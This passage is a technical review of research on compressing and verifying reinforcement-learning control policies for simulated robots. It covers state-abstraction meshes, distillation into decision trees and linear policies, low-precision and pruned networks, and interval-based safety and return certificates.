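A mesh is useful only if it describes the robot's behaviour accurately. Gillen and Byl tested this by estimating how many hops the robot takes before it falls. They recorded the probability of moving from each box to every other box in a matrix, then used the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂:

average hops before a fall ≈ 1 / (1 − λ₂)

For a robot with the same probability p of falling on every hop, λ₂ is 1 − p and the formula gives 1/p. With the largest mesh in this test, the estimate was 110.2 hops, but in 2,500 direct simulations the robot fell after 85 hops on average. The simulated times had a standard deviation of 80 hops, so the standard error of that average is about 1.6 hops, and chance in the simulations cannot explain the gap of about 25 hops.

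Part of the reason may be that the mesh merges the states in each box and simulates the box from one stored state, although another state in the same box might lead to a fall. The estimate did move towards the simulated value as the boxes shrank.

In a finer mesh, with a box width of 0.005, about 20 per cent of the boxes accounted for 90 per cent of all transitions. The states that led to 99 per cent of falls lay close together when plotted on the three main directions of variation. A mesh with small boxes near those states and larger ones elsewhere might predict falls just as well with fewer boxes, but Gillen and Byl did not test this.

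### Simple policies with large meshes

All the policies in these experiments were linear, so the complexity of the formula can't explain why one policy's mesh has 297 boxes and another's has 2,975. The policies differ in the motion that their weights produce.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a push displaces the apex state by one standard deviation and the boxes are 0.1 standard deviations wide. If every hop halves the displacement, it is smaller than a box after four hops, so the robot's current box depends mainly on the last four pushes. If every hop removes only a tenth of the displacement, this takes 22 hops, so the current box depends on a much longer series of pushes, which can combine in many more ways. Two linear policies of the same size can differ in how quickly they shrink a displacement.

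Replacing a neural network with a short formula therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of states. These experiments also do not show that a table could control the robot, because the policies always acted on exact observations and the mesh only recorded where the robot went. Gillen and Byl describe extracting a mesh-based policy as a long-term goal.

### Rewarding a low mesh dimension

The modified reward comes from an earlier paper. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, divide the return of each training episode by the mesh dimension of its trajectory:

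modified return = (1/D) × (sum of rewards)

Lowering D from 2 to 1 doubles the return. The first 200 steps don't count towards D, which gives the robot time to settle into a gait. The algorithm keeps D between 1 and half the number of state values, because otherwise a policy could raise its return by falling over immediately and producing a very short trajectory.

To estimate D, the algorithm counts boxes at widths that differ by a factor of 1.5 and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the width. A straight line fitted to the whole plot tends to underestimate the slope because the plot flattens at both ends, while using only the steepest part tends to overestimate it. Gillen and Byl report both slopes as rough lower and upper estimates of D.

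They trained linear policies with ARS for 750 rounds on the ordinary reward, then 250 on the modified one. The modified results below use the lower estimate as D. The noise test added errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the torques and 0.01 to the observations.

| Robot | Training | D without noise | D with noise | Return without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Baseline | 2.31 to 7.34 | 2.38 to 6.65 | 5469 |
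| | Modified | 0.66 to 2.55 | 1.51 to 3.03 | 4962 |
| Hopper | Baseline | 1.62 to 4.68 | 1.63 to 4.49 | 3461 |
| | Modified | 1.13 to 3.54 | 1.67 to 3.71 | 2941 |
| Walker2d | Baseline | 2.13 to 4.62 | 2.10 to 4.42 | 3758 |
| | Modified | 1.21 to 4.09 | 1.83 to 2.73 | 3339 |

Return fell by 9 per cent on HalfCheetah, 15 per cent on Hopper and 11 per cent on Walker2d. The Walker2d figure leaves out three of the ten modified policies, which stood still instead of walking and so had a very low mesh dimension. Including them brings the loss to 19 per cent. For the Hopper baseline, Gillen and Byl started from policies trained with a different penalty on irregular motion, because ordinary training produced too few good ones.

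With boxes 0.01 wide, one HalfCheetah policy's original gait needed a separate box for each of 10,000 steps. After the extra training, the robot repeated the same five-step cycle almost exactly, so five boxes held all 10,000 states.

Gillen and Byl point out that such exact repetition is possible only in a simulation without noise. The five boxes describe an undisturbed run and include no response for a state outside them. Across the ten HalfCheetah policies, noise raised the lower estimate from 0.66 to 1.51, still well below the baseline's 2.38. On Hopper, noise eliminated the improvement in the lower estimate, although the upper estimate stayed below the baseline.

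The researchers also measured how often the robots failed under larger disturbances. For each robot and type of disturbance, they chose a strength that made the baseline policies fail in roughly a fifth of episodes. Each cell gives the baseline failure rate, then the rate after training with the modified reward.

| Robot | Torque noise | Observation noise | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 24% → 5% | 20% → 2% | 21% → 3% |
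| Hopper | 19% → 10% | 20% → 25% | 17% → 10% |
| Walker2d | 28% → 3% | 18% → 10% | 20% → 0% |

Failures became rarer in every case except Hopper with observation noise. The HalfCheetah results are hard to interpret because the paper defines failure as an early end to the episode, and the standard HalfCheetah task never ends early.

We can use these noise levels to estimate how many boxes a table-based hopper might need. Hopper's observation noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, which corresponds to boxes about 0.07 wide. Extrapolating from the ordinary Hopper mesh's growth between widths of 0.2 and 0.1 gives about 10,000 apex boxes at that width. Even then, the robot might fail in a fifth of episodes. This estimate indicates only the order of magnitude, because it combines policies from two experiments and assumes that the noise level refers to normalised observations.

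### Where coarse grids do help

Coarse grids can still be useful if the policy keeps its exact observations. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Episodic Control with State Abstraction*, used one to speed up training on nine MuJoCo tasks. Their method, NECSA, divides the range of each observation value and torque into equal intervals and stores the average return of past episodes that passed through each resulting box. It then slightly raises the reward for entering boxes whose stored return is above average and lowers it for the others. On Walker2d, NECSA's average return was 3768, compared with 1756 for TD3, the algorithm it builds on.

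The grid usually divided each observed value's range, −10 to 10, into five intervals. Each interval was 4 units wide, so all joint angles between −2 and 2 radians fell into the same one. A policy that received only the centres of the grid's boxes could hardly tell one posture from another. The grid was still good enough for recording which situations tend to go well.

Even with this grid, the robot entered 198,613 boxes during training on Walker2d, 82 per cent of them only once. This count isn't comparable with the Hopper meshes because it includes torques and the varied motions of a policy that is still learning. Finer grids did not always help. Eight intervals per value worked better than ten on Walker2d, which Hu and colleagues attribute to less representative scores in smaller boxes. For Humanoid, five intervals for each of 376 observation values would give 5³⁷⁶ boxes, so they first compressed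 the observation to 24 values with a random matrix.

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, used rounded states to find which of a policy's decisions matter. On CartPole, they rounded the four state values and ignored their signs. They then let the policy choose the action only in the most important rounded states and repeated the previous action in all the others. Using the policy's choice in 31 per cent of the rounded states recovered 90 per cent of the original reward.

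The same approach failed to reach 90 per cent in 6 of 23 Atari games, where the abstraction shrank each image to 18 by 14 pixels and used fewer grey levels. In Boxing, three-quarters of the test states had never appeared while Pouget and colleagues were ranking decisions, so the program mostly repeated its previous action. They suggest a longer ranking run or a better abstraction. Their experiments did not include MuJoCo robots or observation noise.

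### Is noise sensitivity the reason?

A literature search found no study that used a noise test to identify why a state abstraction failed on MuJoCo policies. The claim that noise sensitivity makes these policies hard to abstract is therefore an inference from calculations of the error from grouping states into boxes, together with separate experiments on noise and on meshes.

Other work suggests different reasons why an abstraction might fail. In the Atari experiments, the problem was that the ranking had missed some states. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) argues that single states rarely matter much in complex environments, because actions often have their effect in combination. *ORCAID* (2026), which approximates trained policies with simple rules, gives a reason closer to the noise explanation, warning that small errors can accumulate until the approximation drifts from the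 original trajectories. To reduce this drift, it groups visited states into clusters and collects the policy's actions at random points around each cluster's centre.

A direct test would run one trained policy with each observation replaced by the centre of its box, at several box widths d, and then run it on observations with random errors of standard deviation 0.29d. If the returns matched, a noise test would be enough to predict how coarse the boxes could be. Some existing experiments would need little extra work. For example, *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already tests its saved policies for both trajectory compression and robustness to Gaussian observation noise.

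The failure rates that Gillen and Byl report partly support the inference. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the modified reward lowered both the mesh dimension and the failure rate under observation noise. On Hopper, the dimension fell in noise-free runs, but the failure rate under noise rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The paper doesn't state how many episodes this test used, and if each rate came from 100 episodes, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

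Slow correction could produce both large meshes and sensitivity to noise. A gait that corrects displacements slowly spreads over more boxes when something pushes the robot, and takes longer to recover from a false reading. Mesh size and noise sensitivity could therefore always fall together without the sensitivity causing the large meshes.

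## Can the policy be rewritten as a tree, a formula or a smaller network?

Simple policies often work when they are trained directly on the task, but often fail when they are trained to copy an existing network. Researchers have cut the weights of MuJoCo policies from 32 bits to 2 or 3 and have trained linear policies that walk, both with little loss of return on most robots. But on Walker2d, a decision tree trained to copy a network earned less than half of the network's return, with up to 1,024 possible outputs.

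### How distillation works

Distillation trains a simple policy, the student, to reproduce the actions of a trained network, the expert. Its most basic form is behaviour cloning:

1. Run the expert and record its action in each state.
2. Fit the student to these pairs, as in ordinary regression.
3. Run the student on the robot without the expert.

The student's torques are never exactly right, so in step 3 the robot drifts into states the expert never visited. The recorded data contain no correct actions for those states, and the student's errors there can be much larger.

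Suppose at each step of a T-step episode, the student has a small chance ε of making a mistake that takes the robot off the expert's path. If the robot never returns to it, a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. If it recovers within a step, the expected number is εT. With T = 1000 and ε = 0.0001, the robot spoils about 50 steps if it never recovers and 0.1 if it recovers within a step.

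DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds data from the states that the student itself reaches:

1. Fit a first student by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the student and record the states the robot passes through.
3. Feed those states to the expert and record the actions it outputs.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new student to all of them, and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, along with the expert's corrections.

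The equation for the growth of small errors shows why this matters for a walking robot. Let dₜ be the gap between the student's robot and the expert's, and let eₜ be the difference between the student's torques and those the expert would apply in the same state. While both are small,

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (A + BJ) dₜ + B eₜ

where J is the expert's Jacobian. An imitation error therefore pushes the robot as torque noise would, and the gap then grows or shrinks as it would under the expert. Most of the walking policies that Young and Pugeault measured had positive Lyapunov exponents, so a student could not stay on their exact path for long. The student has to keep eₜ small in all the states it might drift into, and behaviour cloning only trains it on the path itself.

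### Distilled policies on MuJoCo robots

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared these methods by producing about 40,000 students, of which roughly 5,000 controlled MuJoCo robots. The students were linear maps, decision trees and small neural networks, and the experts came from a public collection of trained policies.

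On classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the students almost always matched their experts. On MuJoCo, DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning, but its students still fell short of the experts on average. That average covers every type and size of student, so some may have matched the expert.

Decision trees have a specific difficulty with these robots. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation, such as whether the torso angle is below 0.1, and ends at a leaf that holds the action. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

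| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (not MuJoCo) | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 8898 | 5023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3917 | 1815 | 46% |

The Walker2d tree was also much less consistent, with a spread of 1061 around its average return compared with 401 for the network. Ringer and Tokic think that the limit on leaves probably caused the losses and that a larger tree might do better on Walker2d, but they did not test one on that task.

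They then tried to shrink the trees by deleting the branches the policy used least, rerunning the policy after each round to check the return. Some rarely used branches were essential for a high return, so usage was an imperfect guide to which branches could be deleted. This fits Gillen and Byl's finding that most falls on Hopper started from a small cluster of states.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, the distillation method that Ringer and Tokic build on. It fits ten trees in successive rounds of DAgger and keeps the best. The tests in its trees can also compare two readings, for example whether one joint angle exceeds another by a certain amount. The trees matched the original networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

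The two studies' results for HalfCheetah conflict, although both studies distilled SAC networks trained with the same library. One possible reason is the data used to fit the trees. Ringer and Tokic describe using states the teacher generated, which would make their procedure closer to behaviour cloning than to DAgger. They also used a different version of the task.

The penalty for falling may explain the results of INTERPRETER, which failed on the two tasks where a fall ends the episode and succeeded on the two where episodes never end early.

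### Constant actions and linear leaves

A tree with one fixed action per leaf is poorly suited to a robot that needs continuous correction. While the robot's state stays within a leaf, the torques do not change, so a displacement grows or shrinks as it would without feedback. Correction comes only when the state crosses into another leaf and the torques jump. Such jumps also made the one-input controller rock from side to side.

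The tree's actions are also limited, because a tree with 1,024 leaves can output at most 1,024 combinations of torques. If the gait needs every combination, this allows 32 levels for each of Swimmer's two torques, but only about three for each of the six in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. A real gait needs only some of the combinations, so this calculation overstates the problem, but it is consistent with the results in the table.

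Replacing each fixed action with a linear controller avoids both problems. Suppose a torque is the average of two readings that each run from −1 to 1. A tree with equal boxes and fixed actions needs 20 intervals per reading, or 400 leaves, to stay within 0.05 of the right value. If the torque is the average of three readings, the tree needs 8,000 leaves. A single leaf with a linear controller reproduces the torque exactly for any number of readings.

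Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, built trees of this kind and trained them directly by reinforcement learning. Each leaf's controller uses only a few of the readings, so a person can still follow it. A yes-or-no test gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so earlier methods trained with a gradual version,

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

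where x is the observation, w and b define the test, and α sets how sharp it is. They replaced this with a hard test once training was over, which changed the policy and could lower its performance. Paleja and colleagues apply the hard test during training instead, so the tree that earned the reward is the one they keep.

The trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, with gains of up to 33 per cent in driving tasks, and had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. Four of the six test tasks were driving scenarios, so the results are only weak evidence about legged robots.

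Linear leaves have a drawback if the aim is to tolerate noise, because a linear controller always passes part of the observation error on to the torques. A leaf with a fixed action outputs the same torques despite a small error, unless the state is near the leaf's edge.

### Linear policies trained on the task

Rajeswaran and colleagues in 2017, and Mania and colleagues in 2018, trained linear policies that already show a simple formula can control most of these robots.

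A more recent method adds features written by a language model. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, use it as follows:

1. They record what happens when the robot takes random actions, and give the data to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8.
2. The model writes short programs that each compute one quantity from the observation or the time, such as body posture, the difference between two limbs, or a sine wave.
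3. Augmented random search fits a matrix W that turns these features into torques, a = Wφ, clipped to the motors' limits.
4. They repeat this for six sets of features and keep the best controller.

For comparison with current neural networks, the table includes the full-precision SAC baseline from *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). The three studies used different task versions and amounts of training, so only large differences mean much.

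| Task | Linear policy, 2017 | Written features, 2026 | SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4149 | 3959 | 11,100 |
| Hopper | 3651 | 1155 | 2700 |
| Walker2d | 5234 | 1389 | 5000 |
| Ant | 4607 | 1004 | 5100 |
| Humanoid | 6440 | 473 | 6300 |
| Swimmer | 366 | 321 | not tested |

On HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues' controller ran 213 metres in 1000 steps. Its largest weights were mainly on features of the robot's current state, with smaller ones on the periodic signals, so it relied more on feedback than on a fixed rhythm. But its return was only about 36 per cent of the SAC network's. Ahmed and colleagues compare it with only one neural method on MuJoCo, conservative Q-learning (CQL), using published results. CQL is a very weak baseline on HalfCheetah, where it scored −1.3.

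The returns on Hopper and Walker2d overstate the results, because the robots moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres and earned most of their reward for staying upright. The written features have no clear advantage over raw observations, since the 2017 linear policy scored higher on all six tasks. Running the same search on raw observations would show how much the features contribute.

The 2017 linear policies did about as well as the SAC networks on every shared task except HalfCheetah, but they needed much more training. On Hopper, they took 13,920 episodes to reach a return of 3120, while Kresse and Lampert trained their SAC networks for a million steps, or about 1,000 full episodes.

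Linear policies can therefore walk, so distillation cannot be difficult only because the student is simple. A policy trained directly on the task can learn any gait that its form can stabilise, whereas a student has to reproduce the expert's gait, which may depend on rapid corrections that the simpler form cannot make. This explanation is plausible but untested. A fair test would compare a distilled policy with a directly trained one of the same form and size.

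### Low-precision networks

A computer normally stores each network weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation rounds weights, observations and the signals between layers to a small set of values. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values, so 2 bits allow four.

Kresse and Lampert apply the rounding throughout training, so the network adapts to it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't use that slope to update the weights. It therefore rounds when computing an action but ignores the rounding when computing weight updates.

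They trained ten policies per setting on five MuJoCo tasks, then looked for the smallest SAC network that still matched full precision:

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer (normally 256) | Bits per weight and internal signal | Bits per observation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 |

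If the Hopper policy has the usual two hidden layers, it has 480 weights, which take up about 120 bytes, roughly 2,300 times less than those of the standard network. The HalfCheetah network could not be narrowed, so the storage for its weights fell only by a factor of about 11.

Kresse and Lampert define a match generously, however, counting any policy whose average return is within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. On Hopper, that average is about 2700 with a standard deviation of 700, so a policy could lose a quarter of the return and still count as a match.

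The observations usually needed the most precision. On HalfCheetah, the return began to fall at 5 bits. Kresse and Lampert suggest that rounding the inputs coarsely hides differences between similar sensor readings, while later layers spread the same information over many neurons and can tolerate losing some of it.

Rounding the observations divides them into equal boxes, so these results are also relevant to state abstraction. At 3 bits, the Walker2d network receives one of eight levels for each reading. If those levels span three standard deviations either side of the average, each box is 0.75 standard deviations wide. A network can evidently learn to walk with boxes that coarse, although a full lookup table would be impractically large.

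Rounding a network after training is harder. Kresse and Lampert cite earlier work on a real inverted pendulum in which 4-bit weights mostly preserved a trained policy's return, but 3 bits or fewer caused a substantial loss. They also cite a study that introduced rounding halfway through training and reported large losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d at 4 to 5 bits. The settings differed too much for an exact comparison, but both results suggest a policy performs better at low precision when it is trained that way from the start.

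### Pruned networks

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues gradually pruned PPO policies while training them to resist false observations. HalfCheetah kept its normal return until about 70 per cent of the weights were gone, while Hopper's began to fall beyond about 40 per cent. On Walker2d, the return under attack rose at first but collapsed past 50 per cent.

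The paper's title refers to an upper limit on how strongly the network can react to its input, which Pedley and colleagues calculate by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Deleting a weight can never raise that limit, but it can raise the actual sensitivity, because some weights cancel the effects of others. For example, if two paths through a network contribute slopes of 5 and −4.9 to a torque, the total slope is 0.1, and deleting the second path increases it to 5.

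Kresse and Lampert cite several other studies that pruned much further, removing more than 95 per cent of a network's weights without reducing return. One possible reason for the difference is that Pedley and colleagues also pruned the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares pruning only the policy with pruning both networks on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The success rate was 81 per cent with only the policy pruned, 75 per cent with both pruned and 73 per cent with no pruning.

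The starting size also matters, because a large network has more weights to spare. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed a random share of the weights once, before training, and found that these sparse networks gained more from being made larger than dense networks did. A pruning percentage means little by itself. On Hopper, for example, the low-precision policy has 480 weights, less than 1 per cent of the number in the standard network, but Pedley and colleagues saw performance fall on the same robot after removing less than half of the weights.

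### Noise sensitivity as a possible cause

None of these studies tests whether an expert's sensitivity to noise makes it hard to compress. Pedley and colleagues come closest. They attribute the Walker2d collapse to that robot's instability, which they say amplifies sensitivity, but they did not measure the instability or the sensitivity.

Sensitive robots also aren't necessarily hard to compress in every way. HalfCheetah needed the most precise observations and the widest network, yet it tolerated the most pruning and INTERPRETER's trees could control it. Walker2d managed with 3-bit observations, yet trees did badly on it in both studies, so coarse observations alone are unlikely to explain why trees fail there. Fixed torques, the need to copy an existing gait, and the penalty for falling are plausible alternative explanations.

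Kresse and Lampert tested noise by adding Gaussian errors with standard deviations of up to 0.5 to the normalised observations. At the higher noise levels, the low-precision policies did at least as well as the full-precision ones. Kresse and Lampert suggest that training with rounded observations forces a policy to behave similarly in neighbouring boxes. However, most of the low-precision networks were also narrower, so their smaller size could be part of the reason. The test also measured noise tolerance after compression, so it does not show whether a tolerant policy is easier to compress.

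To test directly whether sensitivity to noise is why the trees fail, one could use DAgger to distil two policies for the same robot, one sensitive and one tolerant, into trees of the same size. Two of the HalfCheetah policies of Chen and colleagues would suit this test: the ordinary one, whose return collapsed under attack, and the one trained with a penalty on changes in its actions, which lost almost no return. If sensitivity is the cause, the tree that copies the second policy should keep a much larger share of its expert's return.

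## What does sensitivity do to attempts at verification?

A policy that reacts strongly to its input can keep a robot steady and still be very hard to verify. Many verification methods bound the robot's movement and the policy's reaction separately, so they can't show that one cancels the other. Existing proofs for legged robots cover only short stretches of motion and very small sensor errors. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) could no longer give a good guarantee for the four-legged Ant at 10 steps of a 1000-step episode, even with errors of at most 1/255 in each observation value.

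### Three things to prove

A certificate is a proven bound on what a policy can do for every input in a stated set. For a robot policy, the bound can apply to the action, the motion or the return:

- The action stays within certain limits for every observation in a box. This proof needs only the policy.
- The robot stays safe for a given number of steps from every starting state in a region. This proof also needs the physics.
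- The return stays above a floor for every permitted sequence of sensor errors. This proof needs the policy, the physics and the reward.

The bound on the action is the easiest to compute, and it has an exact formula for a linear policy. But it doesn't determine safety or return, because a large change in torque can be harmless and a small one can cause a fall. A robot can also stay safe while losing most of its return.

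### How intervals lose precision

Interval analysis replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, then computes bounds on the result by taking the worst case for every term.

Take the one-input controller from the section on measurement, in which the policy's action is a = tanh(8s) and the robot's lean changes as s′ = 1.1s − 0.1a. Suppose the lean starts anywhere within 0.05 of upright:

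1. The term 1.1s lies between −0.055 and 0.055.
2. The action lies between −0.38 and 0.38, so the term 0.1a lies between −0.038 and 0.038.
3. The largest possible difference between the two terms is 0.055 + 0.038, so the next lean lies between −0.093 and 0.093.

The true range is only 0.017 either side of upright. A lean of 0.05 always produces an action of 0.38, which pushes the robot back, so the next lean is 0.055 − 0.038 = 0.017. The interval calculation also includes the case where the robot leans right and its motor pushes it further right, which never happens under this policy.

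The intervals increasingly overestimate the robot's possible lean with each step. After five steps, they allow a lean of 0.53 in either direction, while the robot is within about 0.0001 of upright.

Stronger feedback makes the discrepancy worse. For small leans, a policy with slope k multiplies the lean by 1.1 − 0.1k at each step, but intervals multiply the range by 1.1 + 0.1k:

| Slope of the policy | True factor per step | Factor according to intervals |
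|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Interval bounds are least accurate for the policy that steadies the robot best, and exact for the one that ignores its input and lets the robot fall.

The same loss occurs inside a neural network. In the pruning example from the previous section, where paths with slopes of 5 and −4.9 nearly cancel, an input error of 0.01 changes the torque by 0.001, but interval arithmetic adds the two paths' ranges and gives a bound of 0.099.

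### Splitting the box and keeping the link

One remedy is to divide the starting range into smaller pieces and bound each separately. With four equal pieces, the outermost piece on one side covers leans from 0.025 to 0.05. The action there is at least 0.197, so the next lean is at most 0.055 − 0.020 = 0.035. Starting from any of the other pieces, the robot also ends up within 0.035 of upright. This is inside the original range, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the robot provably never leans more than 0.05.

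The bound overshoots by roughly 0.1 times the policy's slope times the width of a piece, so a steeper policy needs narrower pieces. The number of boxes to check also grows exponentially with the number of observation values. Dividing the range of each of Hopper's 11 observation values into four pieces gives about 4 million boxes, and doing the same for HalfCheetah's 17 gives about 17 billion.

The other remedy is to keep the link between the state and the action. For leans within 0.05, the action is very nearly a straight-line function of the lean:

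a = 7.6s + e, where e is between −0.0076 and 0.0076

Substituting this into the equation for the next lean gives

s′ = 1.1s − 0.1(7.6s + e) = 0.34s − 0.1e

which stays within 0.018 of upright. This is almost the true range, and it requires no splitting. Taylor models extend the idea by using a polynomial in place of the straight line, again with an interval for the remaining error.

The error e comes from the policy's curvature, not its steepness. If the action were exactly 8s, e would be zero and the bound exact. A steep linear policy can therefore be easy to verify, while a policy that switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions is hard.

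### Checking a finite set of regions

Treating each region as one state of a finite model turns the splitting into a state abstraction. The model can be used for proofs only if it includes every place that any state in a region could reach next. Gillen and Byl's mesh doesn't meet this condition, because they simulate only one state per box. A model that does meet it can err only by being too pessimistic.

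Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built finite models of cartpole and pendulum controllers whose actions sometimes fail to execute. They split each region of states until the policy takes the same action throughout every piece. The highest probability of failure in the finite model is then an upper limit on the real probability of failure.

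Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to policies that choose their actions at random:

1. For each region, they compute the lowest and highest probability that the policy gives to each action.
2. If the range for any action is wider than a threshold φ, they split the region.
3. They calculate where each action could take the robot from each piece, and repeat the process from there.
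4. They find the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that is consistent with all the ranges.

The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A steeper policy's probabilities vary faster across a region, so step 2 splits the region more often. In one test on a car that must not hit the car ahead, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 increased the number of regions from 2,662 to 7,609 and lowered the upper bound on the probability of a collision from 12 to 3.1 per cent.

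The shape of the regions can matter even more. In a task where the policy had to keep a ball bouncing, an analysis using rectangles put the chance of failure at no more than 63 per cent. An analysis using octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, proved that the ball never stopped within 20 steps. To save time, both analyses merged regions that lay inside earlier ones. When Bacci and Parker left out this step, the limit for rectangles fell to 0.6 per cent, but the calculation needed 18,890 regions instead of 1,727. The policy was the same each time, so the 63 per cent came entirely from the method of proof.

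Within a three-hour limit, the method reached 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the cars and 6 for an inverted pendulum. These policies choose between two or three actions and receive accurate observations, so the results don't cover sensor noise or continuous torques.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, instead trained the policy on boxes from the start. The network receives the limits of the box that contains the state, so it gives every state in the box the same action. In the one-input example, the range of possible leans would therefore grow by a factor of 1.1 per step rather than 1.9.

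A program then follows every box that the system can reach and checks whether a required property always holds. On the pendulum, it needed 1,100 boxes and two seconds to prove that the pole stays within 90 degrees of upright. On mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, it needed 1.3 million boxes and about 20 minutes. The checks for cartpole and a line of four cars stopped at a limit of 10 million boxes after about four and six hours, respectively. The program had found no violation by then, but the remaining states could still be unsafe.

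Some checks also allowed for disturbances, but these displaced the robot's true state and left the policy's observations correct. Allowing larger displacements increased the number of boxes on mountain car from 1.3 million to 3.9 million. The method can also raise false alarms. A second property of the pendulum failed because the boxes included motions the real system could not make.

Wider boxes would shorten these checks, but they lowered the return on mountain car and cartpole. For their main cartpole policy, Jin and colleagues used boxes only 0.001 wide in each of the four state values.

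### A linear controller for each region

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed action in each box with a linear controller. During training, a network receives the limits of the box and outputs the controller's coefficients. The researchers then extract these coefficients and discard the network, so the proof involves only linear formulas and the physics.

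The tool LinCon verified a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. Two tools for ordinary networks, Polar and Verisig 2.0, completed only two steps before reaching a two-hour limit. On a smaller task called Tora, Verisig 2.0 stopped early because it had lost so much precision that its computed range for the action had grown to 10⁷.

Linear controllers also needed far fewer regions than fixed actions to reach the same reward:

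| Task | Regions with linear controllers | Regions with fixed actions |
|---|---|---|
| B2 (two state variables) | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole (four) | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor (twelve) | 1 | 412 |

The quadrotor policy was therefore a single linear map. The result shows how much easier linear feedback is to verify, but not that the method can handle many regions in 12 dimensions. The comparison with the other tools also involves different policies, which may fly different paths. In a separate noise test, the piecewise-linear policies lost return about as fast as ordinary networks, so they were easier to verify but not noticeably more tolerant of noise.

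### Return floors for MuJoCo robots

Yang and colleagues developed CAROL to prove return floors under false observations. Interval analysis needs a formula for the physics, so CAROL first trains a neural network to predict the robot's next state. It then calculates a floor as follows:

1. Start from a sampled state and form the box of all observations that the permitted errors could produce.
2. Pass the box through the policy to obtain a range of actions.
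3. Pass the range of true states and the range of actions through the learned model, and widen the result to allow for the model's error.
4. Record the lowest reward possible at this step, then return to step 1 with the new range of states.
5. After the chosen number of steps, add up the lowest rewards. Average the totals over many starting states.

In one of the paper's examples, the state starts at 1 and changes as s′ = s + a, plus a random term that averages zero. The reward at each step is s + a, and each observation can be wrong by up to 0.5. With the policy a = s, the expected reward over two steps is 6 without observation errors, and the calculation gives a lower bound of 4 with them. That bound is exact because the action and the state always rise together under this policy. With the stabilising policy a = −s, the second reward would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but interval arithmetic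 would give a range of −1.5 to 1.5.

During training, CAROL penalises the one-step gap between the ordinary reward and the floor, a lower bound on reward. For the final evaluation, Yang and colleagues used CROWN, a slower method that gives tighter bounds. CAROL's floors on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant were higher than those of the algorithm it builds on, but they became poor at 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah. This was with an error limit of 1/255, or about 0.004, well below the errors of 0.05 to 0.075 used in training.

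A policy can have a poor certified floor without being fragile. On Ant, the return of a policy trained with the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues fell by less than 1 per cent under the maximal action difference attack, from 5369 to 5327, but its certified floors were worse than CAROL's. The attack may have missed errors that do more harm, but loose bounds probably account for much of the difference.

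The learned model also weakens the guarantee. The floor applies to the real simulator only if the model's error stays within the allowed margin, which Yang and colleagues set to cover 90 per cent of predictions. Under the theorem's assumptions, the guaranteed chance that all ten predictions in a ten-step calculation stay within the margin is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The theorem therefore subtracts a correction from the floor:

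correction = (1 − 0.9ᵀ) × C

Here T is the number of steps, and C depends on the largest model error and on the Lipschitz constants of the policy, the model and the reward. If q is the policy's constant multiplied by the model's, C contains the factor

(qᵀ + (1 − q)T − 1) / (1 − q)²

At ten steps, this factor is 16 for q = 0.5 but 1,013 for q = 2, so making a policy four times as steep can make the guarantee much weaker. The published floors allow for the error margin but don't include this correction.

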